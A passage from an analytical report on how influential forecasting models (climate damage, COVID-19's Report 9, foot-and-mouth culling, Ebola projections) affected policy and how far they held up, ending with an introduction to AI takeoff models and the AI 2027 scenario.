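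In February 2026 Tina Emambakhsh, an economist at the European Central Bank, was still presenting Phase V to commercial banks as the current long-term set. In her slides, included in Global Credit Data's *NGFS Scenarios In Action* (2026), she advised them to look at relative impacts rather than rely on single figures. The network's strategy of July 2026, *From Principles to Practice*, lists Phase VI, with a better assessment of physical risk, as work still to do, and leaves possible changes to the wider modelling framework for Phase VII. The NGFS's list of publications up to 19 October 2026 does not include Phase VI. PIK, where the retracted paper came from, is helping to develop Phase VI.

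In *Why is the economic impact of climate change so uncertain?*, a 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Somaiya and Holden instead took their damage functions from a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. They found that the choice of damage function causes more uncertainty than the climate projections do, and that economists do not agree on the basic relationship between warming and output. The estimate of a 62 percent loss by 2100 assumed the highest-emission scenario, which, they note, researchers preparing the next climate scenarios now consider implausible.

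### Is climate economics discredited?

Opponents of climate policy used the retraction to discredit much more than one paper. The Washington Free Beacon headlined its report "Apocalypse Not", and The Daily Wire called the study "all bogus". They could point to a real failure, since a prominent journal had published the number and the central banks' network had adopted it within months, although its forecast for 2100 was about three times as large as earlier ones. The economist Lint Barrage told The New York Times that some audiences seem to expect large estimates, and warned that researchers who set out to make a case for action will lose the public's trust.

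But the evidence for serious damage never depended on this paper. In The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change*, Peter Howard and Al McGartland, economists at New York University, report that they removed it from a meta-analysis of 38 studies and still found a loss of 7 percent of world output at 3°C of warming. *Climate damage projections beyond annual temperature*, a separate study, put the loss at 10 percent. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a French research centre, says its own projections, which use other data, are of the same order of magnitude as the retracted ones.

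Howard and McGartland want banks to use the whole pool of studies rather than just one. Using the pool would have limited the harm here, because one bad estimate among 38 changes the average only slightly. It protects less against errors that many of the studies share. Most infer the effects of lasting warming from past variations in weather or climate, and many leave out the same things, such as deaths and sea-level rise.

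## Report 9 and the British lockdown of March 2020

On 16 March 2020 Imperial College London published a 20-page paper estimating that COVID-19 could kill 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything. A week later the British government ordered people to stay at home. The paper, known as Report 9, soon got both credit and blame for the lockdown. But its main conclusions follow from a few lines of arithmetic, and the government had seen most of them before the paper came out.

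### How an epidemic grows and stops

The simplest epidemic model divides a population into people who can still catch a disease, people who are infectious, and people who have recovered or died. Eubank, Eckstrand and colleagues (2020), in *Commentary on Ferguson, et al*, give the equations. If *S* is the share of people who can still catch it and *I* the share who are infectious, then

d*S*/d*t* = −*βSI*
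d*I*/d*t* = *βSI* − *γI*

Here *β* measures how quickly infectious people pass the disease on, and *γ* measures how quickly they stop being infectious. An infectious person infects *βS* others a day for an average of 1/*γ* days, or *βS*/*γ* people in total. This total is the reproduction number, *R*. Infections grow while *R* is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. At the start nobody is immune, so *S* is 1 and *R* has its highest value, R0.

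Suppose R0 is 2.4. *R* drops to 1 when only 1/2.4 of the population, or 42 percent, can still catch the disease, so infections peak after 58 percent have had it. Many people are still infectious at that point and go on to infect others. The share *A* who have caught the disease by the end follows from the final-size equation:

R0 = −ln(1 − *A*) / *A*

For an R0 of 2.4, *A* is about 88 percent.

Governments can lower *β* by keeping people apart. What Imperial called mitigation lowers *R* but not below 1, so the epidemic is slower and smaller and leaves much of the population immune. Suppression lowers *R* below 1, and infections dwindle. Most people can still catch the disease, so the epidemic returns when the restrictions end unless a vaccine has arrived.

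### A simulated country

*Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) used a much more elaborate model, which Neil Ferguson had built to plan for an influenza pandemic. He describes the model in his evidence to the public inquiry into the pandemic, *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023). The program, later named CovidSim, divides a map into one-kilometre squares and fills them with simulated people who match census data. Each person belongs to a household, and most also go to a school, university or workplace. They infect one another by chance at home, at school or work, and in the wider community, with about a third of infections in each setting.

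This detail lets modellers simulate particular rules. For household quarantine, the team assumed that half of households would comply by staying at home for 14 days when a member fell ill. In those households, contacts in the community would fall by 75 percent, but contacts within the household would double. The simple model could represent all of this only as a lower *β*.

| Input | Value in Report 9 | Where it came from |
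|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 (also tried 2.0 to 2.6) | Early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan |
| Infected people who die | 0.9% (likely range 0.4 to 1.4%) | Chinese cases, adjusted for British ages |
| Infected people who need hospital | 4.4% | Chinese cases, adjusted |
| Hospital patients who need critical care | 30% | Early reports from Britain, China and Italy |
| Time in critical care | 10 days | Doctors' judgement |

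The fatality rate was the hardest to estimate because nobody knew how many mild infections doctors had missed. Several countries had flown their citizens home from Wuhan and tested everyone on board. About 1 percent were infected, which implied that the city was finding only one infection in 19. Imperial put the death rate among the cases it found at 18 percent. Dividing by 19 gives a death rate of just under 1 percent of all infections. Later antibody surveys supported the estimate, with most putting the rate in England's first wave between 0.9 and 1.4 percent.

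In the simulation without any response, 81 percent of people caught the virus, and the need for critical-care beds rose to more than 30 times the supply. Ferguson and colleagues called this case unlikely, since people would start avoiding one another without being ordered to. The simulation was therefore a scenario, but it was easy to mistake for a forecast because they wrote that they "would predict" 510,000 deaths.

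| Measures in Great Britain (R0 of 2.4) | Deaths | Critical-care beds needed at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Mitigation: the sick isolate, their households quarantine, over-70s keep their distance | About 250,000 | 40,000 or more |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine, everyone keeps their distance | 87,000 | 11,000 |
| Suppression: the same, with schools and universities closed | 13,000 | 1,800 |

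*Hospitals could provide about 5,000 critical-care beds in an emergency. The suppression figures cover two years, with distancing and closures starting when 100 new critical-care cases appeared in a week and stopping when the number fell to 25.*

Suppression saved far more lives in the model, but distancing had to be in force about three-quarters of the time for two years or more. The team did not estimate the economic cost, and warned that nobody had tried to keep similar measures in place for so long.

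### Checking the results by hand

The final-size equation gave 88 percent infected, and the simulation gave 81. The simulation's figure is probably lower because people keep meeting the same relatives and colleagues, so an infectious person is often surrounded by people who have already had the disease. In a population of about 66 million, the deaths would be

0.81 × 66 million × 0.009 ≈ 480,000

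With 88 percent infected, the result is about 520,000 deaths. The published 510,000 lies between the two estimates. The fatality rate matters much more than the choice of model, since its likely range of 0.4 to 1.4 percent gives about 210,000 to 750,000 deaths.

The prediction about hospitals is just as easy to check. If 53 million people are infected, 4.4 percent of them need hospital care and 30 percent of those need critical care, there would be about 700,000 critical patients. At 10 days each, they would need 7 million days in a bed. It would take 5,000 beds almost four years to provide that, but the epidemic would be over within months. Even if mitigation halved the number of patients and the illness were half as severe as Imperial thought, there would still be far too few beds.

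These two conclusions, that hundreds of thousands would die without a response and that hospitals would be overwhelmed under mitigation, therefore did not depend on CovidSim's code. Other models produced similar results. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020) used a London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine model that tracked groups of people instead of individuals, and Ferguson says the school's results were very similar to his own. This agreement supports the arithmetic more than the inputs, because the research teams used much the same early data.

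The advice on which measures would work did depend on the simulation, and it was less reliable. When the team raised R0 from 2.0 to 2.6, projected deaths without any response rose by about a third, from 410,000 to 550,000. With isolation, quarantine and general distancing, projected deaths more than doubled, from 47,000 to 110,000, and peak demand for critical care rose from well within capacity to three times capacity. Ferguson later put the true R0 in Britain at 2.8 to 3, and at that level only the strictest package would have suppressed the virus. He also acknowledged that the model had probably overstated the benefit of closing primary schools, because young children caught the original strain less easily than adults.

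### The criticism of the code

The program dated from the mid-2000s, and Imperial had not published it when the government was making its decisions. Software engineers who looked at the version released in April 2020 complained that it was badly documented and hard to test, and that it could give different answers from the same starting point. That version was an improvement on the original, because Microsoft and GitHub had helped Imperial reorganise the code before its release. Even Eubank and colleagues, who thought the team's assumptions reasonable, asked why epidemiologists were still using models that were 15 to 20 years old.

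Some variation between runs is intended because the model treats infection as a matter of chance, and modellers average several runs to account for this. A more serious suspicion was that a bug had produced the published numbers. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provided the files needed to reproduce the results tables. The files earned a certificate from CODECHECK, in which independent researchers rerun the code behind a publication, and other outside groups also reproduced the results. A serious bug is therefore an unlikely explanation for the numbers, though the model's assumptions could still be wrong.

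In a 2021 paper in *Nature Computational Science*, Wouter Edeling, Peter Coveney and colleagues examined CovidSim's assumptions. They identified the 19 of its 940 parameters that affected the results most, and found that the model could magnify uncertainty in those inputs by up to 300 percent. Report 9 had varied only a few inputs, such as R0 and the number of critical-care cases that would trigger restrictions. Ferguson told the inquiry that the program was too slow for a wider analysis in the time available.

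The model also left out care homes, where many people died. Its worst case understated deaths by not raising the death rate when hospitals ran out of beds, and overstated them by ignoring people's own caution. Steven Riley, another epidemiologist at Imperial, tried to include both overfull hospitals and caution in a paper in early March. In his model, frightened people slowed the epidemic so much that it lasted up to 18 months, and 400,000 to 1.7 million people died. Ferguson thought the history of epidemics did not support such a long delay, but the result shows that a model can include voluntary caution and still project hundreds of thousands of deaths.

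### Who knew what before 16 March

Imperial published its first estimate of the fatality rate on 10 February. SAGE, the committee of scientists that advises the British government in emergencies, took until the end of the month to accept a rate of 1 percent for planning, partly because some members did not want to depend on one group's work. SAGE then labelled that rate a "reasonable worst case", although Ferguson considered it the most likely value. *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) argues that officials regard a worst case as unlikely almost by definition, so the label may have slowed the response.

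On 3 March SAGE discussed models of mitigation from Imperial and the London School. A summary paper noted that in the worst case the need for hospital beds "will still greatly exceed supply". According to the minutes, infections and deaths would probably be lower than in the worst case.

Report 9 instead attributes its conclusion to findings of "the last few days", when estimates of the need for critical care had doubled. But at a meeting on 1 March, scientists and health officials had assumed that 8 percent of infected people would need hospital care and that 15 percent of those would need critical care. That is 1.2 percent of everyone infected, compared with 1.3 percent using Report 9's inputs. On these figures, anyone who took the planning assumptions seriously could have seen two weeks earlier that hospitals would be overwhelmed.

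It took so long partly because nobody had asked the modellers about suppression. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023* (2023), Riley complains that in February the government wanted to know about closing schools and delaying the peak, but not whether Britain could keep the virus contained. He thought it should have considered a lockdown from 23 January, when Wuhan's began. On 10 March, Ferguson asked officials from the prime minister's office whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. In an email later that day, he warned that the cure could be worse than the disease, but that the worst outcome would be starting with mitigation and abandoning it mid-crisis.

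Hospital data then showed that the danger was immediate. Until mid-March Britain had mostly tested travellers and their contacts, and the detailed case list of 11 March showed only 16 hospital patients with no link to travel. A new count by the National Health Service (NHS), still incomplete, found 350 COVID-19 patients in hospital on 13 March, and there were 2,156 by 21 March. Ferguson calculated that the epidemic was about two weeks further along than the earlier data had indicated. With infections doubling every four days, that meant it was roughly 11 times as large as those data had implied.

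SAGE members were beginning to realise this when they met on 13 March. Ferguson asked the NHS representatives whether hospitals could cope with any of the mitigation scenarios. They said no, for the first time on the record as he recalls. The next day Imperial prepared slides comparing mitigation and suppression for Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. Ferguson believes senior ministers saw them at a meeting on 15 March.

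### Cause or confirmation?

Imperial gave Report 9 to the government on 16 March and published it at 5 p.m. The same day, the government asked people to isolate if they were ill, quarantine with their households and keep their distance from others. Ferguson, who never met ministers during the pandemic, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the report reflected a decision which had "already fundamentally been made the previous day". He has an obvious reason to play down his responsibility for an unpopular policy, but earlier papers and SAGE's minutes support his account of the dates. One of those papers, Imperial's *Timing and triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025), is dated 6 March and covers deaths and hospital demand.

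The modelling as a whole meets the three conditions for documented influence better than Report 9 does alone. The decision has a date, advisers and probably ministers had seen the results, and the government dropped a mitigation plan it had been preparing. It is harder to say how much the models contributed to the change. Italy had already locked down, the hospital count was rising fast, and the NHS had admitted that it could not cope. The models projected a disaster if the government waited, but officials had seen similar projections on 3 March without changing course. The hospital data and the NHS's admission probably made them believe the projections.

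Report 9 was even less directly responsible for the compulsory lockdown of 23 March. The strictest package it simulated had no stay-at-home order and was closer to the measures of 16 to 20 March, which included closing schools. Ferguson thinks newer estimates were pivotal in the decision to lock down. On 20 March he calculated that London's hospitals would run out of emergency capacity within two weeks.

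In the United States, the White House also issued new guidance on 16 March, asking people to work from home where possible and avoid gatherings of more than ten. CNN reported in a headline, reproduced two days later in Links Medicus' *Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions to Reduce COVID19 Mortality and Healthcare Demand* (2020), that American and British strategies had shifted after the "ominous report". Eubank and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the results "appear to have been influential" in both countries. The influence on American policy is plausible, since the timing fits and a figure of 2.2 million American deaths would be hard to ignore. But it is largely asserted, and a headline and an impression are much weaker evidence than the British minutes.

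### Would an earlier lockdown have saved 23,000 lives?

In November 2025 the official inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* estimates that this would have prevented 48 percent of the deaths in England's first wave up to 1 July 2020, or about 23,000 deaths. The inquiry also thought that ministers had no choice by 23 March, but only because they had acted too slowly. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, earlier restrictions might have made the compulsory lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

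Ferguson's team made the estimate with SirCovid, a newer model than CovidSim. SirCovid divides each region's population by age and stage of infection. The team adjusted the model's parameters until its output matched records such as deaths, hospital admissions and antibody surveys, then moved the lockdown from 23 to 16 March and ran it again.

If infections double every four days, they grow 3.4 times in a week, so locking down a week earlier would prevent roughly 70 percent of later deaths, provided that contacts fell just as far. The modelled reduction is smaller, at 48 percent. Ferguson says this is because a milder first wave would have left more people to infect in the autumn, and he describes the figure as covering deaths up to the end of November. The inquiry, however, applies it to deaths up to 1 July, which the autumn could not have affected. The reduction may also be smaller because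 people were already keeping apart after 16 March, so the epidemic had begun to slow before the lockdown.

A columnist for UnHerd (2025) immediately called the finding "simply not credible", citing a review of many studies that found lockdowns had reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 percent on average. But an average over many lockdowns is a poor guide to the value of one week in England while infections were doubling every four days. The two figures may also measure different things, because a legal order adds little if people would have stayed at home anyway, however much staying at home reduces deaths. Sweden brought *R* below 1 mostly with advice, though Ferguson's team found that Sweden took longer to do so than Denmark or Britain.

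That possibility weakens the inquiry's number. The calculation assumes that people would have complied on 16 March as they did on 23 March, after a week of alarming news and school closures. It also attributes the entire reduction in contacts that followed the order to the order itself, though people might have made some of that reduction on their own.

In February 2026 Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson made a narrower and better objection, accusing the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled historical fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). The inquiry mentioned modelling in its summary, but wrote that there "would have been" about 23,000 fewer deaths. Nobody can observe how many people would have died if England had locked down on 16 March, so the figure is the output of a modelled scenario. It also came from a team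 whose leader had told Parliament in June 2020 that acting a week earlier might have halved the deaths.

An earlier lockdown would very likely have saved many lives in the first wave, because infections were growing so fast. The exact number is much less certain. *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an independent report that the British government published in December 2022, recommends comparing at least three models before relying on a result. SAGE's modelling committee regularly did this during the pandemic, and the same modelling groups could simulate the first wave with an earlier lockdown.

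## Epidemic forecasts that cost modellers trust

Nobody can check how many people would have died if Britain had done nothing in March 2020, because the government did act. Most epidemic warnings are hard to score for the same reason. The gap between a projection and the outcome has three parts:

gap = harm prevented by policy + harm prevented by people's own caution + error in the model

Observers can measure only the total gap between an epidemic forecast and the outcome, so modellers can attribute all of it to the policy while critics attribute all of it to model error. The arguments over foot-and-mouth disease in 2001, Ebola in 2014 and the later waves of COVID-19 were largely about how much of the gap each explained.

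### Foot-and-mouth disease and the neighbours' animals

Foot-and-mouth disease is a very contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs. When vets confirmed it in Britain on 20 February 2001, at least 57 farms already had it, according to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002). The traditional response is to ban the movement of livestock and kill the animals on infected farms and on farms known to have had contact with them. But the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry's *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001 Inquiry Report* found that in the first four weeks only one infected farm in ten was culled within 24 hours of the owner's report.

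About a month into the outbreak, the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, set up an advisory group that included three modelling teams. Neil Ferguson belonged to the one from Imperial College. Models of this kind treat a farm, not an animal, as the thing that catches the disease. In simplified form, the rate at which infected farm *i* infects farm *j* is

(infectiousness of *i*) × (susceptibility of *j*) × *K*(*d*ᵢⱼ)

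The first two terms depend on how many cattle and sheep each farm has, and *K* falls as the distance *d*ᵢⱼ between the farms grows. Neighbouring farms are therefore at the greatest risk, and some will already be infected before their animals look ill. Killing the neighbours' animals at once removes hidden infections and leaves the virus fewer farms to reach. Imperial's team recommended slaughter on infected farms within 24 hours and a cull within 1.5 kilometres of them, according to The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease*. From 27 March the government's rule was slaughter within 24 hours on infected farms and within 48 hours on "contiguous" farms, those that shared a boundary with an infected farm. The models implied that this would reduce the total number of animals killed.

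By the end, 2,026 farms had been infected, and the authorities had killed animals on another 8,570 as a precaution, more than four for every infected farm. The contiguous cull accounts for only part of the 8,570, because the authorities also culled sheep within 3 kilometres of infected farms in Cumbria and south-west Scotland. The records do not clearly separate neighbouring farms from other contacts. More than 4 million animals were killed to control the disease and over 2 million more for welfare reasons, mostly because farmers could not move them. Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, put the total at about 10 million, which probably includes young lambs and calves missing from the official count.

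Ferguson says that modelling played a "central role" in the response, and the rule closely resembles what the modellers proposed. However, Farmers Weekly's *Broad backing, but key questions unanswered* reported that the chair of the official inquiry could not find a clear account of how the plan for the contiguous cull emerged.

**The veterinarians' case.** Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues argued in *Destructive tension* (2011) that the movement ban and traditional slaughter had brought the spread under control seven days before the contiguous cull began. The dates partly support this. New cases peaked on 30 March, according to *Foot and Mouth Disease and Cryptosporidiosis*, only three days after the contiguous cull rule took effect. Animals take several days to fall ill and farmers need time to notice, so infections had very probably peaked before the cull could have had much effect.

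They also called the models "severely flawed", partly because of poor data on farms and improbable assumptions about when infected animals give off virus. Both complaints have merit. The inquiry found that the ministry's maps were sometimes several years out of date. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2011, Bryan Charleston and colleagues, including one of the 2001 modellers, found that cattle became infectious, on average, half a day after they first showed signs of illness. That weakens the case for killing healthy-looking herds if farmers report the disease quickly.

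**The modellers' reply** was that an epidemic past its peak can still smoulder for months. Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, simulated the epidemic with and without the contiguous cull, keeping the other culls as they were:

| Neighbouring farms culled | Farms losing animals (95% range) | Length in days |
|---|---|---|
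| None | 13,145 (9,499 to 16,188) | 346 |
| Those at lowest risk | 11,405 (9,105 to 13,186) | 234 |
| A random selection | 10,413 (8,504 to 11,796) | 208 |
| All | 9,223 (7,525 to 11,040) | 195 |
| *Actual epidemic* | *10,598* | *220* |

In the simulation, even a badly aimed cull saved about 1,700 farms on average. But the actual total of 10,598 lies well within the simulated range for no contiguous cull, so the epidemic could have been just as small without one. The model's parameters also came from the 2001 data, which are not direct evidence of what would have happened under another policy.

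Several findings in the same study supported the critics. The precautionary culls had concentrated on small sheep farms at fairly low risk, and earlier work suggested that the share of these farms that were infected could have been as low as a few percent. At 3 percent, that would be about 260 of 8,570. Poor targeting probably added another 1,000 to 2,000 farms to the losses. The benefit also depended on where an outbreak started, which made a national rule hard to justify even on the modellers' own results. With prompt slaughter, culling neighbours reduced the simulated losses from 9,207 farms to 6,018 for an outbreak starting in Cumbria, but raised them from 28 to 29 for one starting in Norfolk.

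The forecasts of the epidemic's size were quite good. On 11 March the agriculture minister said on television that he was "absolutely certain" the disease was under control. The next day, the ministry's own scientists tentatively expected 1,000 to 2,000 cases. At a 2002 debate summarised by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2002), one speaker defended the cull by saying that the epidemic had closely followed the predicted course. But a good match with the culls in place is little evidence of their effect, since cases would also have fallen if the movement ban had been the main cause of the decline. Kitching and colleagues wrote that "unvalidated predictive models" had driven the policy and that public disgust at the slaughter turned politicians towards vaccination.

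### Ebola and the 1.4 million cases

In September 2014 Ebola was spreading quickly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. On 23 September the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a projection by Martin Meltzer and colleagues that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if neither control measures nor people's behaviour changed.

The figure of 550,000 did not account for unreported cases. To correct for these, the team calculated how many treatment beds the reported cases should have filled on one day, 28 August, and compared this with the number in use. The comparison suggested that there were 2.5 times as many cases as reported, which raised the figure to about 1.4 million.

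The projection is easy to reproduce. Liberia had about 1,400 reported cases at the end of August, and the CDC estimated that they were doubling every 15 to 20 days. Over the 145 days to 20 January, that gives

1,400 × 2^(145/20) ≈ 210,000 to 1,400 × 2^(145/15) ≈ 1.1 million

Cases in Sierra Leone were doubling only every 30 to 40 days, which gives a projection of fewer than 30,000 cases there. Nearly all of the 1.4 million would therefore have been in Liberia, about a third of its population. Changing the doubling time by five days changes the projection fivefold, and the factor of 2.5 multiplies any resulting error.

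By 20 January the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases. Reported cases should be compared with the uncorrected projection, which was nearly 30 times too high. Journalists usually compared the 1.4 million projection with about 28,600, the final count for the whole epidemic, including Guinea.

Foreign aid explains only a small part of this gap. New cases in Liberia began to fall in the autumn, before most of the foreign treatment centres opened. *The New York Times* reported in April 2015 that the 11 units built by the American military had treated 28 Ebola patients in total, and that nine of the units had treated none. Aid did more in Sierra Leone, where Adam Kucharski and colleagues estimated that extra beds prevented about 57,000 cases, reported and unreported, which is about 4 percent of 1.4 million.

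Changes in behaviour and local control measures probably mattered more in Liberia. Families stopped washing and touching the dead, neighbourhoods isolated the sick, and burial teams took away bodies. It is hard to separate what people did on their own from what the government and aid workers persuaded them to do.

The largest part of the gap, though, probably came from extending a constant growth rate for almost five months. On the same day as the CDC, the World Health Organization's Ebola team projected just over 20,000 cases in the three countries by 2 November if control did not improve. The count was about 13,000, so a similar assumption over about six weeks overestimated cases by about half. Gerardo Chowell and colleagues later found that growth within districts was often slower than exponential. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* shows that the relative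 growth rate of that epidemic also fell over time. Growth slows partly because infections cluster and local chains run out of new contacts, and partly because people who see their neighbours die become careful. The error from assuming constant growth therefore overlaps with the effect of changes in behaviour.

The CDC had stated its condition clearly, and its director, Tom Frieden, said he did not expect the worst case. The CDC's paper also included a scenario in which 70 percent of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated by late December, and the epidemic was nearly over by 20 January. That scenario was much closer to what happened and more useful for planning a response, but it received far less attention than the 1.4 million figure.

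Officials have since credited the large number with mobilising aid. It may well have helped, particularly with Congress, which approved $5.4 billion in December. But President Obama announced the military mission on 16 September, and the UN Security Council declared the outbreak a threat to peace two days later, both before the projection was published. Officials could have seen earlier versions, so their claim is plausible, but for the largest early commitments it rests mostly on assertion.

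### British projections after the first wave

Three British projections became standard examples of failed COVID-19 modelling, although only one was a forecast:

| When | Offered as | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Scenario | Up to 4,000 deaths a day | About 1,300 a day in January 2021, after further lockdowns and a new variant |
| July 2021 | Forecast | 100,000 cases a day | A peak of just over 60,000, then about 25,000 |
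| December 2021 | Scenario | 600 to 6,000 deaths a day in England at the peak | Fewer than 300 a day |

On 31 October 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England. The chart shown at the press conference had curves from four modelling groups, and the highest reached about 4,000 deaths a day in December. Ferguson, whose group supplied one of the curves, explains that they were "reasonably bad" winter scenarios, more than two weeks old, and didn't account for the regional restrictions introduced in mid-October. A slide leaked to the BBC called the scenarios forecasts. SAGE never considered them before or after the decision, and Ferguson found their apparent use to justify a lockdown "problematic".

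The highest curve was too high even before the lockdown began, so the lockdown could not have caused the error. Critics, including Carl Heneghan, pointed out within days that the curve showed about 1,000 deaths a day at the start of November, when the real number was between 200 and 300. The best simple test of a warning that people act on is to compare it with events in the days or weeks before the action could have had any effect.

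The case for acting did not depend on that chart. SAGE had newer projections in which hospital admissions would pass April's level during November. Those also look too high, since admissions in the middle of the month were only a little over half of April's peak, and infections took about nine days on average to lead to admission. But hospitals were filling, and modellers had also erred in the other direction. In July 2020 they had given the government a "reasonable worst case" for the winter, in which more than 64,000 people could die in hospital between September and March if the country failed to bring *R* below 1 from December. There were 85,000 COVID-19 deaths in that period, partly because the new Alpha variant spread faster and was more severe. The newspapers that had mocked the 4,000 figure gave this underestimate less coverage.

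In July 2021, as England was about to lift nearly all its remaining restrictions, Ferguson told the BBC that it was "almost inevitable" that Britain would reach 100,000 cases a day. His group's projections and the modelling committee's both suggested that this would happen within one or two weeks. Instead, cases fell for two weeks and then levelled off for months. They didn't pass 100,000 a day until December, when another variant was spreading.

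The government was removing rules at the time, so no new policy can explain why the forecast was wrong, which makes it the clearest failure of the three. The European football championship may have raised contacts temporarily, and the contact-tracing app was sending very large numbers of people instructions to isolate. Ferguson acknowledges that modellers still have no definitive explanation. He called his statement ill-advised and said he had learned from it to be more careful in public.

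The Omicron variant reached Britain in late November 2021. On 8 December the government announced "Plan B", which included working from home and more use of masks. Modellers then projected a peak of 600 to 6,000 deaths a day in England if the government did nothing more. The cabinet added no major restrictions before or after Christmas, and deaths stayed below 300 a day.

Imperial's scenarios and those behind the range of 600 to 6,000 deaths a day all assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta. There was no reliable British data yet. Early reports from South Africa suggested a milder disease, but its population is younger and had a different history of infection and vaccination. The first quantitative studies of severity appeared on 21 and 23 December. Later data indicated that the risk of death from Omicron was 69 percent lower than from Delta. Multiplying the range by 0.31 gives roughly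 190 to 1,900 deaths a day, and the actual result fell within this range, near the lower end. Most of the error came from the assumption about severity, and the rest of the calculation was reasonable, if pessimistic.

Modellers lacked the data to assume that the disease was mild, but that does not explain why they left out a run in which it was. Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling committee, gave another reason in a Twitter exchange with Fraser Nelson, the editor of *The Spectator*. He said the committee generally modelled what officials asked for, and officials were interested in situations that required a decision. Planning for outcomes that would overwhelm hospitals is sensible, but ministers were deciding whether to act at all, so they also needed to know that a mild outcome was possible. Adding the run would have taken almost no work. In an email on 6 December, Ferguson told the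 government's advisers that they could scale the hospital admissions and deaths in proportion to severity.

Ministers may have held back for political reasons, since nearly 100 Conservative MPs had voted against COVID-19 passes the week before the cabinet met. This explains the decision at least as well as the failure of earlier projections does.

### What the modelling committee changed

From November 2020 the committee regularly added simple scenarios to its projections, with transmission slightly above and below the latest estimate. According to *Chapter 5*, it was already combining several models' results to estimate *R* and make projections a few weeks ahead, but for longer scenarios it kept the models separate and looked at why they differed. Combining them would not have helped with Omicron, because the groups shared a wrong assumption.

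The most useful change came with the 2021 plan for ending England's third lockdown, under which the government lifted restrictions in four steps, several weeks apart. Before each step, modellers published a range of possible outcomes for different levels of transmission. Afterwards they compared the new data with the range and updated their assumptions before the next step. Because the scenarios included the policy the government intended to follow, anyone could check them against events within weeks.

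The check still could not show what would have happened under a different policy. When the Delta variant spread, the government delayed the last step by four weeks. Imperial later used another model to estimate that the delay had cut the peak in hospital admissions to about a third of what it would otherwise have been.

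## How AI takeoff and risk models work

AI takeoff is the period in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities rise from about human level to far above it. Models of takeoff have a threshold similar to the one in epidemic models. Better AI does more AI research, which makes better AI, and the outcome depends on whether each round of improvement takes less time than the last. Epidemiologists can fit their models to earlier epidemics, but nobody has yet seen an AI takeoff, so takeoff modellers have to guess many of their inputs.

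Other models estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and say less about when.

### The feedback loop

Software has doubled, in these models, when the same computers can do twice as much useful AI work. Let *r* be the number of software doublings that researchers gain each time they double their total research effort to date. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. But if AI does the research, doubling the software also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. Each doubling therefore takes

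2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. Suppose the first one takes six months:

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | Equally long | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 20 months | 87 months | 27 years |

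Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. When *r* is 1.2, the equation fits infinitely many doublings into 55 months, which would make the software infinitely efficient. The equation leaves out the limit that real software must hit before then.

It also treats research as pure thinking, although researchers need computers to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses an equation that includes both, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, sets out:

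software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If computing power stays fixed, doubling the AI labour raises research effort by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling then takes 1.22 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89 times. The explosion becomes a slowdown even though *r* has not changed, so better measurements of *r* would not resolve this structural uncertainty.

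### Models based on computing power

Early forecasters compared computers with the brain. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match people by 2010, and later changed the date to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, allowed for improving software, and got a median date of 2050.

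Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, added the feedback loop in 2023. His model splits research on software and chips into many tasks. It tracks "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the tasks, which makes both software and chips improve faster. Davidson could estimate growth in spending and computing power from data, but he had to judge how much effective compute would automate all tasks, and how much less would automate the first 20 percent. With his choices, the model gave general human-level AI in 2040, and he thought going from 20 to 100 percent automation would take about three years.

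Computing power and software then improved faster than he had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, putting the newer data into his model moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. In the story, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and is superintelligent by the end of that year. The team, which became known as the AI Futures Project, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

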